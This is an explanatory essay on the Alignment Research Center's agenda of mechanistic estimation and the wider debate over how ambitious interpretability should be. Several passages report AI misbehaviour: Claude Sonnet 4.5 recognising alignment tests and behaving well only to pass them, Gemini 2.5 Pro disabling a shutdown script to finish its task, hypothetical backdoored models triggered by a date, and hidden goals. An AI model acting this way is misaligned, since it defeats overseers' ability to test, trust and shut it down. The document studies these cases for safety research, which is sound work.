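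ARC believes the conjecture because a network's average output shouldn't differ much from the default guess without a reason. For example, a simple heuristic argument might put the average output of a circuit that reads 100 bits at 0.5 when the true average is 0.49, a gap that would show up in about 10,000 samples. One reason could be that several gates reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can describe the resulting correlations. Another could be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance about 502 of their 1,024 settings give a 1. The explanation then only needs to identify the ten bits, because G can compute the average by running all 1,024 settings.

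If the budget allows only 512 runs, G can check half of the settings and count the others as 0.5. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC expects gains this modest to be common enough that it conjectures only that G can match sampling in general. It hopes for a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

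Even if the principle is true, someone still has to find the explanation. In ARC's "train and explain" version, a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation as the weights change. It may take no longer than training, up to a constant factor. If the two take equally long, the total compute is about twice that of training alone.

The estimator G does not have to check the explanation π it receives, so a false explanation can lead to a bad estimate. A compact proof, by contrast, gives a valid bound even when the interpretation behind it is false. ARC accepts bad estimates in some cases because the train-and-explain version requires accuracy on average over training runs. According to ARC, checking π would multiply the time the estimator needs by the length of the weights. One good estimate could be luck, so it is weak evidence for an explanation, and researchers have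 to test the method on many networks.

### Small networks that resist explanation

Researchers can try both scores on *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. The networks perform simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

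These are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time. Each keeps a hidden state h of d neurons, starts it at zero, and updates it with the rule

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh · h_t + W_hi · x_t),

where x_t is the number it has just read and ReLU sets negative values to zero. After the last number, a third table of weights turns the hidden state into one score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

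| Weights | Hidden neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling | Full understanding by surprise accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Errs about once in 13,000 | Much more efficient | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal | More or less, but less clear |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate | No |

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The smallest network's decision depends on the difference between its two scores, which has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The coefficients are positive and depend on which of six regions of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four regions, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees the right answer. In the other two, a perfect network would need equal coefficients, and the actual coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only in a sliver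 beside the line x₀ = x₁. The sliver's area gives an error rate of about one in 2π × 2,048, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Calculating this estimate takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

The explanation uses 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four weights exceeds 1 in size, takes 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in four of the regions takes another 4, and checking that the coefficients are nearly equal in the other two takes 22. ARC counts this as full understanding, which it defines as a total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimization that selected the network. ARC didn't measure the optimization, but judged 40 bits plausible because making the coefficients so nearly equal probably required optimization during training.

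The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them one by one soon becomes infeasible. The surprise of such an explanation would eventually exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights. For the 32-weight network, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. They produced two estimates, which take different amounts of compute and roughly match the efficiency of sampling.

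For the network with 432 weights, the researchers had to look for meaningful features in the hidden state, much as other interpretability researchers do. They found that neurons 2 and 4 hardly depend on the rest of the network. Neuron 2 approximately holds the largest number before the most recent one, or zero if all of those earlier numbers are negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the most recent number raised that maximum. These formulas follow from the weights through the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Three more neurons build on these two, including neurons 1 and 6, which each compute a maximum that leaves out one earlier number and then subtract the most recent number from it.

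Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC's researchers hand-built a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 hidden neurons. It is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained network.

The researchers found explicit formulas for only five neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the handmade one. The formulas are also approximate, with larger errors for more complex neurons. Five neurons with explicit formulas and a working imitation would be a respectable result in ordinary circuit analysis, but ARC calls the explanation incomplete because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the 95.3%.

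Sampling is a hard baseline to match at this size because one run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. A thousand runs take fewer than three million and estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match this with a mechanistic method, and suggests testing the method on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. It would consider success a major breakthrough, and thinks full understanding would be harder still. Any large language model can easily perform the same task, so ARC argues that people who hope to understand language models completely should first be able to understand a network like this one.

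### Where the estimates already work

On wide networks with random weights, Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates already need less arithmetic than sampling, by a factor of the width in theory and sometimes by a factor of more than 100 in tests. They often took longer to run, because nobody had tuned the code for the hardware. With as much arithmetic as N samples require, the algorithm could sometimes estimate the probability of an event 100 times rarer than 1/N with a relative error below 30%, even though N samples would usually not include the event. The algorithm doesn't carry over to trained networks, because it starts by treating activations as normally distributed and tracks only the simplest departures from that, while training can make more complicated ones important.

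Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, extended these successes to other problems with random ingredients. One is random 3-SAT, where the task is to estimate how many true/false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. None of these problems has learned parameters, so an explanation has nothing to describe. The results show that G can compete with sampling when π is empty, but an interpretability researcher would supply π.

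ARC first seriously tried to handle learned weights in networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the output weights. Here π lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, which an algorithm could collect during training. G then has to sum an infinite series built from these coefficients, and by November 2025 ARC had only partly worked out how to do this.

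Mike Winer wrote in June 2026 that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's best guess is that advice should be some form of compression that describes a process that would typically produce weights like the network's. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed specify the whole network, but that short program takes an enormous amount of compute to run. Useful advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. Interpretability findings don't usually take this form. A finding such as "this head copies names" would have to become part of a procedure for generating the head's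 weights.

### Rare outputs and the estimation contest

A predictive score should matter most for events that almost never happen, because sampling is weakest there. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No realistic number of tests would reveal the bad behaviour beforehand, but it could become common once that year arrived.

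ARC researchers studied a small version of the problem in 2024, before they formulated the matching sampling principle. They estimated the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Some of their methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations. Others used importance sampling, which oversamples inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. Both kinds did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. It uses the model's internals only to choose which inputs to run.

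In 2026, Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* did something similar on a larger scale by inviting anyone to improve on its algorithms for random networks. Contestants' programs received a network's weights and had to estimate its average outputs under a fixed compute budget. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, scored each program by multiplying its squared error in the last layer by the share of the budget it used, with that share counted as at least one half. The lowest score won. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

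Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, much deeper than those on which ARC had shown its best results. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. To give methods like ARC's a better chance, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep for Phase 2. Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

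jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, compiled the contestants' write-ups with help from a language model, so the details deserve some caution. Plain sampling scored about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. A new mechanistic estimator scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about two and a half times worse, even though its error was 77% lower than that of a standard version of ARC's method. One of the leading entries scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, seven times better than plain sampling. It ran the network on inputs spread evenly over all directions instead of choosing them at random, a technique known as quasi-Monte Carlo.

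That entry's designers also used the weights to estimate the average activations in the ninth layer. They compared these estimates with the averages from their chosen inputs and used the difference to correct the final result, which cut the remaining error by about 18%. In another contestant's experiment, an estimator given the true means and covariances at every layer would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than this leading entry. Mechanistic methods seem to lose on deep networks largely because they carry small errors from layer to layer, not because means and covariances hold too little information.

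The contest also showed how hard it is to measure compute fairly. Two entries scored far lower than any published technique could explain, and they disappeared from the leaderboard without a public explanation when Phase 1 closed. ARC had warned from the start that contestants could cheat the program that counted their arithmetic. For Phase 2, the organizers banned any computation outside that program. If researchers train AI systems to explain networks and reward them for accuracy per unit of compute, the researchers will have to close the same loopholes.

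The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so no program can check whether an estimator meets the third condition of the matching sampling principle. ARC looked for a substitute that a program could check. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N. Its total over all budgets is infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite total. If so, researchers might have found mechanistic estimators just by searching for ones with this property.

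Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that this stronger conjecture is very likely false. They had found estimators with a finite total for several problems, including random logical formulas, before an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related version of the conjecture. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The matching sampling principle could still hold, because the counterexample rules out only a guaranteed advantage over sampling. ARC describes the result as a small setback for the principle and a larger one for the hope of replacing "mechanistic" with something simple and formal.

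The substitute had another weakness that didn't depend on the counterexample. Hilton and colleagues point out that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which are not mechanistic, often beat sampling in the same way. ARC still sometimes finds the property helpful as a target for AI systems that search for estimators, but someone then has to judge whether the winning estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure or only chose its samples well.

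## Whether formalization adds anything to empirical interpretability

ARC's mathematics has so far worked best on untrained networks, while interpretability researchers have found circuits and features in trained models without it. Since 2024, people inside and outside ARC have publicly debated whether interpretability needs a mathematical theory of explanation and whether ARC is building the right one.

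### Vaintrob's objection and Hilton's answer

In ARC's 2024 research overview, Jacob Hilton set out the plan as a diagram. The goal at the top is to design AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Heuristic explanations are at the bottom, and everything else depends on them. ARC hopes they will let researchers estimate the probability of rare outputs and notice when an output has an abnormal cause. These two abilities should help keep systems safe on unfamiliar inputs and make them report honestly what they know.

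Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to the subject from mathematics, replied in a comment that nothing yet shows heuristic explanations belong at the bottom of the diagram. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who believes all of physics can arise from cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules. Wolfram could draw the same kind of diagram with cellular automata at the bottom. Physicists might well find automata interesting or useful, but Wolfram would be making the much stronger claim that one particular route leads to a complete theory.

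Vaintrob sees heuristic arguments as a way of stating which parts of a system we may treat as noise or as independent. He thinks this is worth studying but separate from two other good ideas in ARC's plan: a principled way to decide which of two interpretations is more correct, and an alarm for unusual behaviour that works without a complete explanation. In his view, ARC had connected the three only by loose association. He also wanted the work to be tied more closely to real networks. For example, he asked what independence assumption would capture the random texture of a cat's fur in an image network, and said that ARC had no guess.

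Vaintrob raised the same doubt about ARC's links to existing work. Gross's compact proofs start from an interpretation, so Vaintrob thinks the natural way to relax a proof is ordinary interpretability. Surprise accounting can score an existing interpretation, but it doesn't show how to find one. As a precedent, he mentioned that some researchers once hoped formalizing causal claims would give interpretability better foundations, but the resulting techniques instead became one ingredient of ordinary analysis. This is roughly what happened to causal scrubbing, whose resampling step is more widely used than the full algorithm.

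Hilton said this was probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since ARC began work on heuristic explanations, and that his reply didn't fully rebut it. He listed four possible commitments, each more specific than the last, and said how firmly he held each.

| What ARC should look for | Hilton's position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Explanations that are primarily mathematical, not stories in words | Comfortable defending this |
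| A version that fits ideas from information theory about valid explanations, as surprise accounting does | Quite promising |
| A version loosely based on independence assumptions | A reasonable best guess, but ARC shouldn't be wedded to it |
| A version that satisfies a specific list of properties for heuristic estimators | Probably too specific, and ARC had focused on it too much |

Most of Vaintrob's comment is about the last two rows, which Hilton held loosely or not at all. Hilton also proposed that ARC should not cling to intuitive requirements it can't tie to an application, and should look for concrete cases that would quickly either lead it to abandon its intuitions or convince other people of them. He added that ARC should do some research that doesn't depend on the form of explanation, such as work on rare outputs, and stay alert to ideas from rival theories. He thought ARC was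 already doing all of this to some extent.

### Mathematics before or after the facts

Hilton gave several reasons for wanting mathematical explanations. One is that AI systems may have concepts that people have no words for, which verbal explanations couldn't describe. He saw little evidence that this wasn't already a problem. Another is that ARC tries to make worst-case assumptions about future systems, and he couldn't see how anyone would analyze verbal explanations theoretically. He considered empirical safety research more promising overall, but thought it already got a disproportionate share of the effort. Different empirical methods could also rely on the same facts about today's systems and fail together if those facts changed.

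He also rejected the idea that a very complicated system can only be studied piecemeal. Gradient descent is a simple, automatic procedure that produces complicated networks, so a similarly simple procedure might find their explanations. This argument wouldn't apply to brains, which nobody trains this way.

Vaintrob agreed that nobody is likely to find a simple explanation of how an AI system works. He expects a complicated formalism in a language that doesn't exist yet, and takes this as a reason not to guess its form in advance. His example is quantum field theory, one of the most mathematical parts of physics. Physicists first observed that some quite different systems behave alike on a large scale. Lev Landau and others then identified the class of systems for which this holds, and much of the deep mathematics developed from that work. Vaintrob thinks that if physicists had tried to analyze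 magnet-like systems in full generality, they would have made overambitious claims. He conceded that mathematicians such as Andrew Wiles and Grigori Perelman had succeeded by working persistently on one hard problem, so ARC's bet isn't necessarily a bad one.

Vaintrob had a more specific objection to worst-case reasoning, which is that a theory of networks could rely on some assumptions and still be robust. A theorist may fear that any assumption about realistic networks will fail once training pushes against it. That fear is sensible for exact assumptions, such as that some number in the network is zero, because the smallest change breaks them. But many useful assumptions in physics survive any small change to the system. Vaintrob expects a theory that uses assumptions of this sort to have much more elegant mathematics than one with no assumptions.

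Hilton replied that their views didn't seem far apart. He cited the heuristic estimate for Max-of-K as an early attempt to turn an interpretability story into something semi-formal, and said that more ambitious work of the same kind was under way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved further in the direction Vaintrob recommended. ARC's Mike Winer says its researchers now work through one type of network or computation at a time, and still learn important lessons from each. But most of these cases have random parameters, so ARC learns little from them about what training puts into a network.

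The worst case still shapes ARC's plan in one respect. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. Studying a finished network would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled like this, so ARC wants to watch training and record each structure as it forms. This is a serious objection to interpreting models only after training if something in training scrambles them. Winer offers no evidence that ordinary training does so, and researchers have recovered at least parts of the mechanism in many finished networks.

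### Whether beating baselines is a fair test

Hilton's remaining reason was that interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods on useful tasks, so it was still largely unproven. He said the same of every approach to alignment that AI companies weren't already using, including ARC's.

Vaintrob answered that most science would fail this test. Darwin would get no credit until his ideas helped someone breed better crops, and Einstein's relativity would count as unproductive until the atomic bomb. He preferred to ask whether interpretability has made progress in understanding networks, or made principled predictions that could have turned out false. He thought the answer was plainly yes, citing circuits for arithmetic and copying, and strong evidence for superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

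Another commenter disputed the last example. Researchers have strong evidence that individual neurons usually do more than one thing and that networks represent more things than they have dimensions, but the commenter argued that people could have predicted both without looking inside a network. The commenter thought interpretability research had produced the opposite idea, that each neuron might have one meaning, and that this idea now looked worse than the default guess.

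Vaintrob then made the narrower claim that sparse autoencoders find features that people can understand more easily than the directions found by principal component analysis, an older method that finds where activations vary most. He hadn't expected this. The commenter replied that each sparse feature accounts for only a tiny part of what a model does, and that if researchers replaced either kind of feature with human explanations, the model would perform about as well as one with almost no training. Vaintrob agreed that the explanations' overall score is negligible but still regarded the result as a real, modest discovery. Researchers made it without a formal theory of explanation, but they needed a numerical score to see how little of the model it covered.

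Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has since adopted a test much like Hilton's. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. It now measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly trying to reduce their approximation error, and came to regret not using such tasks earlier. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

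*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for tying research to objective tasks, and the team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. In alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model was often recognizing the tests and behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing being tested from the model's activations as it ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers needed access to the model's activations, but not a deep understanding of the model.

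In another case, the team didn't need to examine the model's internals to explain its behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they specified in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied.

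When a baseline beats an elaborate method, the method was unnecessary for that question but may still be useful for a different one. Changing a prompt can settle why a confused model resisted shutdown, but it may not expose a model that hides its reasons, which is the case that worries ARC. Researchers can study this case by training a model to have a secret goal and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Google DeepMind counts this as a proxy task, along with any prediction that an experiment could falsify. For example, if a model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations, removing that direction should stop it from refusing.

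With tasks this broad, the pragmatic test is close to the one Vaintrob wanted. The remaining dispute is whether a finding must also outperform simpler methods. Requiring this seems fair when researchers recommend a technique to others, but premature when they are still finding out what networks contain. A 2026 post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, warns that the two tests tend to merge in practice. Interpretability researchers must do extra work before they can attempt a task, and are then compared with people who skipped that work. Projects survive if they beat the baseline, whether or not anyone understands more.

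ARC chose random sampling with the same compute as its baseline. Its methods have beaten this baseline on wide random networks, but not on trained networks of any complexity. So by Hilton's own measure, formal methods are at least as unproven as the interpretability work he was criticizing.

### Matolcsi's verdict

David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and had become very sceptical of its plan by the time he left. In a series of posts in 2025, he argued that if the plan fails, people should judge ARC's results by the standards of ordinary interpretability. By then ARC's daily work consisted mostly of empirical projects much like other people's, and he didn't think it should get less credit for them because it had also had an ambitious plan. He thought there was a decent chance that the work would produce a neat technique, as mechanistic interpretability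 had produced sparse autoencoders.

Matolcsi thought a general theory much less likely. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has given them a formal language as logicians did for proofs. Matolcsi said that doing so would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and that ARC hadn't got very far with it and had made it a lower priority. He said ARC's researchers usually gave their most ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, which he considered much too high.

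Hilton replied that, in his personal opinion, the best case for ARC rested on an outcome between the full plan and lucky by-products. He hoped for a framework for heuristic arguments developed well enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He expected this to be useful for the same reason that a complete mechanistic account of a network would be, even if nobody could yet say what it would be used for.

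Matolcsi asked for an example of a worthwhile use that didn't first require ARC to solve the problem of empirical regularities. After talking to colleagues, Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was basically right. The only candidate they had found was estimating the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe on precisely defined inputs. Hilton didn't find it compelling, partly because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real-world data. The middle goal therefore depends on one of the hardest parts of the full plan. Hilton still thought it would be easier to solve explanations first, because the problem of empirical regularities should become more concrete afterwards. But he had moved towards Matolcsi's view, and now thought both were worth working on in parallel to some extent.

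In 2026 Paul Christiano replied to Matolcsi's posts that ARC now had clearer and bolder answers to most of his questions. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond. His verdict therefore applies to the agenda of early 2025, before ARC had the matching sampling principle.

### Christiano's bet

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano explains why he is leading ARC again. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he regards ARC as the most promising single backup plan.

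The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. For example, people may be surprised at first if simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, but in essentially every such case they have eventually found an analysis that agrees with the experiment. Christiano thinks this assumption is very likely to hold for neural networks too. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so that gradient descent could find explanations as it finds models. He gives this less than a 50% chance.

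He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He argues that very few other projects offer as much, and that if every comparable safety project were as promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall a lot.

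He considers ambitious mechanistic interpretability the approach closest to ARC's, especially where researchers want explanations reliable enough to train a model against. He thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to work, though he admits to bias and gives no figure for the alternative. When a reader asked how detailed an understanding ARC wanted, he said it had to be exhaustive, and that ARC couldn't yet achieve this even for the simplest networks. He doubted that any other interpretability method could either, but said that ARC's fairly precise idea of what "explain" means makes it obvious that the work is unfinished.

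A reply in the same discussion illustrates this. A reader said that a private tool had already computed the accuracy of ARC's 432-weight network from its weights. According to an AI-written summary of the tool, the calculation and random sampling both gave 0.953019. A correct calculation wouldn't normally match a sample so closely, because reducing the typical sampling error to one in a million would take tens of billions of runs. The tool may instead have accounted for the errors in one particular sample. The summary also omits how much compute the calculation took, which ARC's criterion depends on. It would be much harder to identify what was missing with only a verbal standard of understanding.

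ARC's idea of success doesn't require an explanation that people can read, as Christiano's example of a chess program shows. With a good explanation, an algorithm could estimate the program's chances of winning. If the program sometimes chose not to play well, the estimate would fall in exactly those games. But the output wouldn't include a readable statement that the program wasn't trying, and the explanation wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess.

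Another reader doubted that a better explanation of the computation would settle questions of alignment. The reader argued that whether an employee has done what a manager wanted depends on what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken and who else was affected. These facts aren't in the employee's head, and similar facts about a model's task aren't in its weights. Christiano answered that ARC is starting with quantities that have exact definitions. It would later have to identify things that lack exact definitions, such as whether a diamond is really in the vault, and he said his ideas about this were far from complete. Winer calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. Mathematics can make an answer more precise, but someone still has to choose the question first, as they do in interpretability.

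### The split within interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier debate, the sceptic complained that current work explained little of models' performance and was far from useful. Introducing an interview with Nanda in 2025, Robert Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". Google DeepMind's reasons for doubt include the persistent approximation error of sparse autoencoders and the way networks compensate when researchers disable a part. Modern AI agents also reason in long chains and use outside tools, so the algorithm to be explained is far larger. The team still regards complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) acknowledges that the field is often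 dismissed but says that its success stories are multiplying fast.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. He compares today's methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. As evidence of progress, he notes that the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while OpenAI's weight-sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, researchers trained those sparse models to be easy to read.

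Gao wants formal tests that measure whether a circuit is faithful, such as causal scrubbing or a successor to it, but he doesn't ask for ARC's theory of estimation. He says that the strongest tests anyone can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. They also have little incentive to adopt harder tests, because their results won't look any more impressive. To fix this, he wants the field to value rigour more.

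A commenter on Gao's post objected that no person can hold all the detail in a large model. The commenter added that answering just one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model spoils the answer, and that backup heads and negative heads make even a reasonable heuristic argument hard in practice. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly points out that drivers can't list all the subconscious factors behind a decision, and concludes that spelling out everything behind an AI's decisions is probably intractable.

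These objections are stronger against Gao than against ARC, which would accept an explanation as large as the model and have a program use it. But ARC still has to find the hidden structure. People also can't inspect an unreadable explanation for mistakes, so they have to rely on the quality of its predictions.

Another of Gao's commenters, who supports ambitious work, argues that many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then select or train models to reduce it, which also rewards models that hide the behaviour better. The commenter thinks that a deeper understanding could let researchers correct the cause instead. Christiano sees a similar problem with training in general, since two models can behave identically on all the training data for different reasons, and a training signal based only on behaviour would be the same for both.

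Neither camp had won the argument by late 2026. The complaint about the pragmatic trap dates from 2026. One of Christiano's readers thought the field had largely given up on ambitious work, and that this was a mistake. But such work has continued on small models, including the 2026 study of individual weights in sparse networks. Christiano says he really likes ambitious interpretability, finds both it and ARC's agenda extremely hard, and understands why people choose something more pragmatic.

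### What would count against each side

Christiano has taken the greatest risk of being proved wrong soon, saying that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. It can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational problem by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity. Winer has said that continued failure to turn structure into advice would be a huge red flag. These commitments test the agenda as a whole better than they test the first of the two bets, because an explanation that nobody has found may still exist.

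Evidence could also refute Vaintrob's criticism. He said he would bet with some confidence against the idea that the best theory will grow out of independence assumptions. If ARC used such assumptions to explain small trained networks that other methods had failed to explain, he would have good reason to reconsider. He recommended that ARC keep looking for interesting results on toy systems.

Google DeepMind says it would welcome a complicated method, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering, if it verifiably worked on an important task. Repeated successes of this kind would count against the team's decision to pivot, as would evidence that proxy tasks are poor guides to future models. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception. For individual projects, its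 researchers aim to know within about two weeks whether an exploratory idea shows promise, and drop it if it doesn't.

Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but sets no deadline for finding out whether it is. He defines progress as scoring above zero on increasingly strong tests, so years of work without such scores would be evidence against his position. One of his supporters would call a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with substantial help from AI systems. By that standard, ambitious interpretability could remain promising after many more disappointing results than Christiano's bet could.
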